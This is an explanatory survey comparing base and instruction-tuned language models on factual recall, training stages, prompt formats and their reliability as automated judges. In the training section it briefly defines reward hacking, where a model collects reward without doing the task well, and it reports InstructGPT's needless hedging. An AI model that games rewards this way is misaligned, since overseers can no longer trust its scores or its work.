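# Base and instruction-tuned language models compared: factual recall and reliability as automated judges

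## What base models, instruction-tuned models and automated judges are

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. An instruction-tuned model, or tuned model for short, is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Chatbots run on tuned models. A base model and the tuned model made from it form a matched pair. For example, Google released both pretrained (base) and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). Gemma 3 models range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, which are the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts.

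Researchers and companies also use language models as judges to score, compare or mark the output of other models. The judge can be the base version of a model, which only predicts text, or the instruction-tuned version, which people normally talk to. The two share an architecture and most of their training, but they can differ in factual recall (answering factual questions from the weights alone, without documents or search), in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and in how evenly they score.

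Researchers can compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model only if the developer publishes both. Companies that sell a model only through an online interface offer no base version. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) therefore uses open model families for its main tests, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, which have a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage of training. Researchers can only infer whether findings from these families also apply to the strongest commercial systems.

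### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed the network a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or parts of words). At each position, they adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is −log p(next token | preceding text). The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so an error repeated on a thousand web pages is treated the same as an equally common fact. But a model cannot reliably predict the figure that follows "Lake Victoria has an area of" unless its weights store that figure in some form, so a base model acquires facts by learning to predict text.

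*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with every stage of development open to inspection. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve their performance on code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and then trained them to handle long documents. The midtraining text deliberately includes some instructions and worked reasoning. A recent base model may therefore already have been trained to predict requests and answers, which makes the distinction between base and instruction-tuned models less sharp than the definitions suggest.

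Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same kind of next-token loss as before. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning the base model GPT-3 using about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. The SFT set for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples, and other language models wrote many of the answers.

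Preference tuning starts from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form that Ouyang and colleagues used, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For every pair of answers the loss was

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)),

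where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other's. In the last step the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. As *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, it takes triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a less preferred one, and makes the preferred answer likelier than the other.

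Both methods reward an answer only for being better than the one it is compared with, and a person doesn't have to choose the better answer. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model's answer would generally be better.

The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. In Olmo 3, the mathematics checker returns 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, the code checker runs test cases, and a third checker confirms that a reply obeys constraints stated in the prompt. The model produces a group of answers to each question, and training weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average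 is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and training makes the right ones more likely. This method rewards correctness, but only on tasks that have a check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers chose this method over RLHF because every one of their prompts had such a check, so they could avoid using a reward model and introducing its errors.

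Ordinary conversation has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues used a tuned model, Qwen3 32B, as a judge. It graded each reply between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without. Judges thus help train new models as well as evaluate finished ones, and a judge's tendencies can pass into the models it grades.

Some developers don't follow this order. Those working on reasoning and agents often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts the stages with hard, checkable rewards before those with softer rewards from judges or reward models. This is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the task well.

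The later training stages added little to the computation used for GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the reinforcement learning that produced InstructGPT took 60. The later stages' share has since grown. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed about 47 days for its base training and about 9 for the rest. Even so, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes as influential the view that the later stages add little knowledge and mainly teach format and style. If that view is right, the two models in a matched pair should hold much the same facts, and any difference in their answers would have to come from how they retrieve them.

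### Completion prompts and chat prompts

A completion prompt is an unfinished text for the model to continue, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is". A chat prompt is a request, such as "What is the total area of Lake Victoria?", inside the conversation format that the developers used in tuning. In Gemma 3's format, a special marker and the word "user" precede the question, another marker closes the user's turn, and a third marks where the model's answer begins. Chat software adds these markers without showing them to the user.

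A base model can continue the unfinished sentence in many reasonable ways, such as with "shared by three countries" or a figure in square miles. Examples in the prompt narrow the choice. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, built their prompts from completed lines in a fixed pattern. One prompt opens with "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres." A line of the same form gives the area of the Bodensee, and the last line breaks off after "The total area of Vygozero is". The pattern establishes the unit, the number format and the length of the answer.

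Their rule for base models was "Never ask a question." For areas, they used five examples, one from each fifth of the range of known values, so that the examples would not bias the answer towards one size. Some of their other questions had no correct answer, such as the city where a living person died, so about a third of the examples for those questions read "none". They also cut each output at the first line break, because the model may continue the pattern by adding another lake after Vygozero.

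Without examples in the prompt, a base model may treat a question as the start of some other document, such as an exam paper or a list of exercises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. When they asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story assignments. They picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they add that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. Two of the researchers also each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and GPT-3 with the best of these texts became one of the team's baselines.

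SFT trains a model on requests paired with answers, so a tuned model often needs no examples in the prompt. Developers therefore test base and tuned models differently. The Gemma team gave its base models five examples on the factual question sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and tested the tuned models without examples on a largely different set of benchmarks. The difference between two such published scores would reflect the prompts and questions as well as the models.

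The two versions can be compared fairly because both can be run with either prompt. A tuned model still predicts the next token, so it can also continue an unfinished sentence. Examples are useful to tuned models too, and Khalil and Mourad included six in their chat prompts for them. When both models in a matched pair receive the same completion prompt, any difference in their answers comes from the weights.

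### What a judge does

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the three jobs that judges usually do.

The simplest method is to have the judge score one text, with a prompt such as "Rate this German translation of the English sentence from 0 to 9." Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, used a similar prompt that told the judge to consider fluency and faithfulness to the original and to output only the score. Scoring takes little compute because each text needs only one call to the judge. But scores may not reflect a small difference between two good answers, and they can shift when a different model is the judge.

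A judge can also compare two texts, as in "Which answer explains the water cycle better, A or B, or is it a tie?" The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues instructs the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The number of pairs rises quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty.

The third job is marking an answer against a reference, a known correct answer given to the judge. For example, the judge might be asked, "The reference is 68,800 square kilometres and the model answered 'about 69,000'; is that correct?" Zheng and colleagues used references for mathematics problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends them particularly for factual tasks, where the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

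All three jobs begin with an instruction, which is the simplest reason tuned models became the default judges. An evaluator needs a number or a letter in a fixed place, thousands of times, and a base model may continue the prompt with something else. Zheng and colleagues also wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and they argued that models trained with RLHF already reflect human preferences. They were dissatisfied with existing tests of knowledge, which could not effectively distinguish base models from the tuned ones that users liked far better. The early tuned judge was therefore meant to predict which answer people would prefer. The same models now also mark answers for factual accuracy, which is a different job.

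None of the training stages directly rewards even-handed rating. SFT rewards resemblance to the example answers, and preference tuning rewards whatever the people or programs that chose the winners favoured. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They had also told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. A judge with the same tendency could rate a cautious answer above a plain, correct one. Researchers can measure whether tuned judges do such things by comparing a matched pair, because the base model shows how the judge behaved before tuning.

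### The finding that raised the question

The suspicion that tuning makes models worse at some tasks goes back to the same InstructGPT paper of March 2022. The labelers clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but after RLHF the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks: SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a given passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text), and a set of French sentences to translate into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax".

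They reduced the losses on all the affected benchmarks by adding updates during reinforcement learning that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The tuned model then overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Strengthening the penalty for drifting from the SFT model worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

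These benchmarks all give the model the text it needs, a passage in SQuAD and DROP and a sentence in translation tasks. The 2022 result therefore showed that tuning can weaken some of a model's abilities, but left open whether it weakens recall of facts from the weights. Khalil and Mourad tested that directly in 2026 and found that the base model did better.

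## Measuring factual recall in a base model and its tuned version

A tuned model may answer fewer factual questions than its base model either because tuning changed its weights or because its prompt was less suitable. To separate the two causes, Khalil and Mourad ran the base model on a completion prompt, the tuned model on a chat prompt, and the tuned model on that same completion prompt.

The recall gap is the base model's score minus the tuned model's score on the same completion prompt. On questions about the areas of places, the base version of gemma-3-27b scored 0.880 and the tuned version scored 0.580 on the completion prompt, a recall gap of 0.30. The tuned version scored 0.590 in chat, only 0.01 higher, so the chat format doesn't explain its low score.

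### Four pairs on the same questions

The questions come from a 2026 competition in which entrants had to supply missing facts using a model of at most 32 billion parameters, without search or further training. They cover six kinds of fact: areas, seating capacities, countries' land borders, the stock exchanges that list a company, the cities where people died, and award winners. Areas and capacities are the easiest to mark, because the answer is one number and the scorer accepts anything within 5% of the reference. The reference area for Lake Victoria is 68,800 square kilometres, for example, so any answer from 65,360 to 72,240 is marked correct.

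To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad asked each candidate 100 questions about area in several wordings, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and sampled 8 to 12 answers. A model got a question right if its most frequent answer was right. They also recorded the sampling ceiling, the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer was right. Four of the model families they tried had both a base and a tuned version.

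| Pair | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Sampling ceiling, base to tuned | Whole-task loss from the tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 to 0.69 | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 to 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 to 0.87 | 0.016 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 to 0.77 | 0.000 |

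The recall gap on areas is 0.30 and 0.40 in the two Gemma 3 pairs, but only 0.05 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.08 for gemma-2-27b. With 100 questions, the standard error of each gap is about 0.07, assuming the two scores are independent, so chance alone could produce the small gaps but not the large ones.

Khalil and Mourad scored each model using the prompt wording that worked best for it, and they picked that wording on the same 100 questions they used for scoring. This raises every score a little, and most for models whose results vary a lot between wordings. They advise using the scores to rank models, not to predict the score from one fixed prompt.

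On the completion prompt, the tuned version of gemma-2-27b scored 0.64 and that of its 27-billion-parameter successor scored 0.58, although the successor's base model recalled far more areas. Testing only the tuned versions would therefore give a misleading comparison of the two models. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the loss of recall depends on how a developer tunes a particular model and isn't inherent in instruction tuning.

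### From areas to the whole task

On the full test of 475 questions, base gemma-3-27b scored 0.684 and the tuned version in chat scored 0.568, a difference of 0.116. The base model scored higher on every kind of fact. Tuning hurt recall of exact figures most, lowering scores by 0.203 on areas and 0.156 on seating capacities. The drop was about 0.09 on both cities of death and stock exchanges, 0.067 on award winners and 0.012 on borders. Both versions answered almost all the border questions correctly, which left little room for a difference.

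The two systems in this comparison differ in more than their prompts. The completion system sampled between 64 and 256 answers to each question and kept those that recurred often enough. The chat system drew each sample with a different hint about how to approach the question, asked the model for a yes or no on each candidate answer, and combined the evidence using a regression fitted to the training questions.

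Khalil and Mourad therefore also ran the completion system with the tuned weights and changed nothing else. The gap fell from 0.116 to 0.085, so about a quarter of the original difference came from the prompt and the method around it, and the rest from the weights. The same swap also lowered gemma-3-12b's score by 0.085, from 0.602 to 0.517. It lowered Mistral-Nemo's score by 0.016 and left gemma-2-27b's unchanged.

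Khalil and Mourad developed the completion system around a base model, so it might favour base models generally. They refitted the thresholds for the other models but kept the prompts. The zero for gemma-2-27b is the best evidence against a general bias, because a system that favoured all base models should have favoured that one too.

### Whether the tuned model has forgotten

Khalil and Mourad measured a sampling ceiling of 0.69 for tuned gemma-3-27b and 0.95 for the base model, and concluded that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned". Elsewhere they write only that such facts become extremely rare in its output. Their measurements support this much weaker claim, but not the first.

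If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten samples, a 72% chance in 128, and a 92% chance in 256. A recall ceiling estimated from 8 to 12 samples will therefore miss most facts that the model produces once in a hundred attempts.

Tuning can also make a model's answers less varied, which makes a correct answer less likely to appear among several samples even if the model has lost no knowledge. Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, the right one with 0.2, and four other answers with 0.05 each. The right answer has an 89% chance of appearing in ten samples. Cutting the sampling temperature to a third would cube every probability and rescale them to add up to 1. The right answer's probability would then fall to about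 0.036 and its chance of appearing in ten samples to about 30%, although it would still be the model's second choice. Loss of variety is a recognised effect of the later training stages, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B to find out where it happens.

When base gemma-3-27b's most frequent answer was wrong, the right answer still appeared among its samples for about 58% of the questions (0.07 out of 0.12). For the tuned version, the share was about 24% (0.10 out of 0.41). The share was 36% for gemma-2-27b and about 65% for Mistral-Nemo, both before and after tuning. More changed in the Gemma 3 models than the choice of top answer, but the published figures can't distinguish erased facts from a narrower spread of answers, since either would produce this pattern.

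Further training can bring back answers that a model seems to lack. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) took three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (labelled "base" in their tables), sampled 128 answers to each test question, and then trained the models by reinforcement learning on other factual questions. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. When none of the original 128 samples contained the right answer, the trained models still gave it as their first choice 6% to 13% of the time. Since the training hadn't supplied those facts, at least some of them must have been in the weights already.

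A better test of forgetting would be to sample several hundred answers from tuned gemma-3-27b at different temperatures, or to measure the probability it assigns to the correct figure.

### Ranking the right word

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, used a measure that avoids sampling. They cut off sentences from academic papers just before a technical term and recorded the correct token's rank in the model's whole vocabulary. For example, the target for "This finding is consistent with the theory of infectious disease spread in highly coupled" is "metapopulation". When a term had several tokens, they ranked each one after supplying the correct earlier tokens, then averaged the ranks.

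Ranks are useful because they don't depend on how sharply a model concentrates its probability. In the example above, cubing the probabilities made the right answer much less likely to be sampled but left it in second place. If tuning only narrowed the spread of answers in this uniform way, the right answer would have the same rank in a base model and its tuned version.

Sharma and colleagues compared six pairs of base and tuned models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, in the fields of artificial intelligence, physics and society, population biology, and economics. They gave both versions the same unfinished sentences, and the base models generally ranked the right terms higher. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 did worse in all four fields after tuning, while Qwen2-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B declined less and occasionally improved. The size of the decline varied greatly between models, as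 it did in Khalil and Mourad's four pairs.

The ranks may measure something besides knowledge, however. Finishing a sentence from a paper also takes familiarity with academic writing, and a model tuned for conversation could lose some of that while keeping the facts. Several terms may also fit the same gap. Sharma and colleagues checked their method against 281 prompts taken by hand from a deep learning textbook, and the two sets of ranks correlated at 0.99. That check covered only base models, so it doesn't show whether the measure is equally fair to tuned ones. Their result makes it less likely that a loss of variety is the whole explanation, but they tested technical vocabulary in small models, not Gemma 3's recall of lake areas.

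### How marking can exaggerate the gap

Names and phrases are harder to mark than numbers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave four pairs of models 400 questions from TriviaQA and marked the answers in several ways. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization. "Contains" accepts any answer that includes a reference answer. People also marked every answer, following guidelines to accept any correct answer, however wordy. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 400, with the base model first and the tuned model second.

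| Pair | Exact match | Contains | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 187 / 96 | 203 / 156 | 249 / 224 |
| Llama-2 13B | 224 / 1 | 240 / 185 | 291 / 226 |
| Llama-2 70B | 255 / 145 | 272 / 238 | 335 / 289 |
| Mistral 7B | 238 / 81 | 229 / 176 | 287 / 243 |

By exact match, tuned Llama-2 13B got one question right out of 400. People marked 226 of its answers correct. It was putting the right names into sentences, even though its prompt told it to answer in a few words. The choice of marking method changes this pair's gap from about 56 percentage points to about 16. ("Contains" isn't free of problems either. The Mistral base model's score on it is lower than its exact-match score, which should be impossible under these definitions.)

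The gap remains when people mark the answers. It ranges from about 6 points for Llama-2 7B to about 16 for Llama-2 13B. In the 70B pair, only the base model was right on almost 14% of the questions (roughly 55), and only the tuned model was right on 2.5% (roughly 10).

Thakur and colleagues considered two explanations: the tuned models might handle the prompt worse, or tuning might have made them "unlearn" facts. To decide between them, they sorted the 70B models' errors by hand. Most types of error, including unintelligible answers, were about equally common in both versions, but the tuned model more often gave plausible but wrong names. For example, when asked who was the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the base model correctly answered Sunil Gavaskar, while the tuned model answered Sachin Tendulkar.

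This makes confusion over the format an unlikely cause. But the tuned model's prompt contained instructions as well as the five worked examples that both models received, so Thakur and colleagues did not compare the models with only the weights changed. A single answer to each question also shows only a model's first choice, and Gavaskar may have been the tuned model's second choice.

### Refusals and empty answers

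Nearly a fifth of the questions in Khalil and Mourad's task have no correct answer. The scorer gives full marks for an empty answer to such a question and nothing for a guess. The competition's baseline system never left an answer empty, so it scored zero on all of these questions.

The whole-task gap of 0.116 therefore reflects both factual recall and the decision to give no answer. Khalil and Mourad's system first checked whether the person was still alive, then named a city of death only if at least 40% of 128 samples agreed on it. Its precision on these questions was 0.900 and its recall 0.630, so it rarely named a wrong city but left out many right ones. Every area and capacity question has an answer, so the gaps of 0.203 and 0.156 on those questions measure factual recall more cleanly.

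When a model declines an answerable question, its score depends on how the scorer treats refusals. Suppose a base model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while its tuned version declines 20 and gets 55 of the other 80 right. The base model scores higher if refusals count as wrong (60% to 55%), but the tuned model scores higher if the scorer leaves them out (69% to 60%). Neither score shows whether the tuned model could have answered the 20 questions it declined.

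*Stick to What You Know* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B Instruct through its training stages on questions that call for long answers. After preference tuning with DPO, the model made more claims that the evidence supported, but it also refused more often. A comparison of recall should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Thakur and colleagues counted refusals in a residual category of errors that was about as common in the base model as in the tuned one, so refusals don't explain the gap between those two models.

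### An opposite result on lists

Although some comparisons favour the base model, the tuned versions of three recent models clearly beat their base versions in *ListQA*. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions for this test that each ask for a list of three to ten items, such as the songs by one artist that received a particular nomination between two dates. A program splits each answer into items and pairs them with the reference items, and a judge then marks each pair.

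| Model | Base | Tuned | Tuned, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.1 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4.9 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.2 |

The prompts differed, however. The tuned models received only instructions and a question. The base models received the same instructions, five worked examples and the question, inside a minimal chat template. Because the weights and the prompt changed together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that it does, since a base model needs examples to produce a list at all. They are right that it needs examples, but they didn't give the tuned models the base models' prompt.

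The base models' prompt also broke Khalil and Mourad's rule against asking a base model a question. It also used a chat template, which can cause other problems. In a related experiment, Ettinger and colleagues added chat markers to midtraining text, and the resulting models printed the markers in their answers. The models' score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer find the answers. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran put the template in the prompt rather than the training text, so any effect may be quite different in size.

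Formatting failures explain at most part of the result. Base Gemma 4 produced no list for 13.9% of the questions, against 2.0% for the tuned version, and answers without a list score zero. Excluding them, and assuming the other answers are typical, raises the base model's score only from 9.1 to about 10.6, still well below 16. Base Qwen 3.5 9B failed to produce a list slightly less often than its tuned version but still scored lower. It did, however, mix the two permitted list styles in 34% of its answers, compared with 11% after tuning.

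The scoring may also favour short lists. The score for a question is twice the number of correct items divided by the total number of items in the model's list and the reference list. If the reference has four items, a model that gives two correct items and no others scores 0.67. A model that gives eight items, three of them correct, scores 0.50, although it recalled more facts. Tuned Gemma 4 gave fewer than three items in 29.0% of its answers, compared with 3.6% for the base model. Longer lists from the base models could therefore have lowered their scores, though Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran don't report how many correct items each version produced.

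Asking for lists doesn't by itself reverse the gap, since Khalil and Mourad's questions about awards and borders also call for lists, and the base model did better on both. But that model had completion prompts and dozens of samples per question, while ListQA took a single answer. ListQA's questions also require a model to apply dates and other conditions to what it recalls, which tuning may well improve. ListQA's models are also newer, so their developers may have found ways of tuning that preserve or improve recall. The prompts probably contribute to the difference between the two results, but only running all three models on matched completion prompts would show how much.

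### Scores after each training stage

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which stage of training changed its recall. Ettinger and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of their model, after each of the later stages, including scores on PopQA and MMLU. PopQA asks short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, and the model has to produce the answer. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

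| Test and model size | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 32B | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| MMLU, 32B | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA, 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | – |
| MMLU, 7B | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | – |

The later training stages both raised and lowered factual recall. DPO raised the PopQA score by about four points at both model sizes. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by more than that gain in the larger model and by a quarter of the gain in the smaller one. These changes aren't noise, since scores vary by only about 0.16 points between repeated runs.

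The table has no column for the base model, and the step from the base model to SFT may matter most. Ettinger and colleagues give MMLU scores for the base models, 76.2 for the larger and 66.9 for the smaller, but they used a different set-up. The later versions wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, using up to 32,768 tokens, so the rise from 76.2 to 85.3 doesn't show that the model stored more facts.

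Another reason MMLU is a poor measure of recall is that a model only has to recognise the right answer among those on offer. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think both scored 85.4 on MMLU, but 24.3 and 31.9 on PopQA. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning one model on a specialised subject cut its exact-match score on TriviaQA from 65.03 to 43.95, while its MMLU score held steady or rose slightly. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that teaching new facts to small tuned models made their scores collapse on tests that require written answers, but barely changed their MMLU scores.

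*Stick to What You Know* found that reinforcement learning raised the share of claims supported by evidence in long answers from the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B. A model can raise this share by leaving out doubtful claims, so the result is compatible with lower scores on PopQA, where the model must name one particular fact.

### Whether reasoning training restores recall

Training a model to reason has not restored recall in the tests so far. Khalil and Mourad ran two tuned versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on the area questions, one of them trained to think at length before answering. On chat prompts both scored 0.43. On completion prompts the thinking version scored 0.41 and the ordinary one 0.43, and on the whole task they scored 0.510 and 0.551 respectively. Ettinger and colleagues extended the larger Olmo 3 model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, which improved its mathematics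 and instruction following, but its PopQA score fell by a point.

Reasoning at the time of answering raised the tuned models' ListQA scores by 2.7 to 4.8 points. Some of the gain came from better list formatting, with Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's rate of correct formatting rising from 51.7% to 90.1%. When Yang and colleagues asked their tuned models to reason step by step before answering short factual questions, the results were inconsistent across models and question sets.

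Yang and colleagues got much larger gains by forbidding written reasoning and rewarding the model only for correct answers. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, scores rose from 30.15% to 46.39% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.79% to 36.91% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 21.42% to 34.12% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on TriviaQA and PopQA also rose. Training with SFT or DPO on the same kind of question helped far less.

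How answers were marked also mattered during training. Yang and colleagues used a judge that accepted different phrasings of the right answer. When they switched to exact match, Llama's gain on Natural Questions shrank from about 16 points to 2, because the model received too few rewards to learn from.

The method failed on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The three models started at 3.6% to 5.4% correct and stayed close to that, with Llama's score falling slightly. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen right answers that a model produces at least occasionally, and these models almost never produced them on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues also didn't test the original base models, so we can't tell whether their gains restored some or all of the recall lost in tuning, or exceeded what the base models could recall.

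## Why a tuned model can miss facts its base model recalls

When a tuned model fails a question that its base model answers correctly, tuning may have erased the fact, or the fact may still be in the weights but the model no longer produces it when asked. Or the tuned model may have given the right answer in a form that the scorer rejects.

A researcher can check for scoring errors by reading the rejected answers, or by asking again with examples of the expected format. To test whether the model still stores a fact, the researcher can rephrase the question, offer the right answer among several choices, or supply the start of the answer. Loss of the fact is the hardest explanation to establish, because even when every attempt to recover the fact has failed, a better attempt might still succeed.

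### Right answers in the wrong form

*Knowing but Not Saying* draws this distinction for models trained on a specialised subject. The researchers fine-tuned three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-choice medical questions whose training answers give the correct option followed by an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B was a base model, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were already instruction-tuned. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

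To find out why Llama's TriviaQA score fell by 21 points, the researchers tested the same facts in two formats. Exact match on open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8, but accuracy barely changed when the model chose from a list of answers. The model also ranked the first token of the right answer highest about as often as before.

In a set of 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had failed by exact match, 232 (77.3%) of the fine-tuned model's answers were too wordy or in the wrong format. The others were wrong names, refusals, and valid answers that exact match had rejected. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 270 of the 300 (90%) correctly, so the examples must have corrected at least 38 of the other 68 failures.

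The prompt is better evidence than the multiple-choice scores, because the model had just been trained on multiple-choice questions and practice with that format could have hidden some loss. The training answers also contained explanations, which probably made the model wordier. Other tuning data might produce a different mix of failures.

Formatting can't explain the whole recall gap in released chat models. The gap remained in Thakur and colleagues' study, where people graded the answers, and on Khalil and Mourad's area questions, whose answers are single numbers.

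### Facts that a model stores but doesn't produce

A chat model can often complete an answer that it fails to start. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 released tuned models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. For example, a model asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might receive "P" and have to finish "Paris". The main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and at least 40% in 13 of the 16 models.

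A model could guess Paris from the cue "P" without having stored the fact. As one check, Sok and colleagues had two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that a cue had corrected in the 8-billion-parameter model, and for 62% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

For a stricter check, the researchers gave each question two cues: the start of the right answer, and the start of a wrong answer of the same type that the model had rated about equally likely. The four models tested continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore held some information about the right answers, but the margin is modest, so some of the corrected errors may have been lucky guesses.

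Sok and colleagues tested 16 models, including the tuned Gemma 3 27B, but no base models. Their results show that chat models fail to produce some facts they store, but don't show that tuning causes the failure. Researchers could test this by giving the same cues to a base model and its tuned version. If tuning only blocks access to facts, the cues should close much of the gap between the two.

Training can create this kind of failure. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented countries and capitals. One copy was trained on each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B," and the other on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a line of dialogue. Both copies then received identical training on new facts, all written as statements.

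Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts. On the prompt "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts made no difference.

Jang and colleagues could also switch retrieval on and off by swapping hidden states, the lists of numbers from which a model predicts its next token. When they replaced the hidden state just before the answer in the failing prompt with the one from the working prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a question about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), so the swap wasn't simply supplying the answer.

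Failure on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a fact. But tuned Gemma 3 27B did equally badly on chat and completion prompts. Jang and colleagues also used small models and facts that appeared in only one form, whereas pretraining text may state a real fact in many ways. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B already got 60.3% right on the list prompt after training only on statements.

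### How learning new facts disturbs old ones

SFT examples can contain facts that the base model never learned. Later work on how such examples affect the model's existing knowledge builds on *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), who first sorted questions by how reliably a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, could answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of four examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded 16 random samples and the model's answer at temperature zero, where it picks the most likely token at every step.

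| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Temperature-zero answer right with all ten sets | 24% |
| Maybe known | Temperature-zero answer right with some sets | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in random samples | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

"Unknown" doesn't quite mean absent, since 160 samples can miss a fact that the model produces only rarely.

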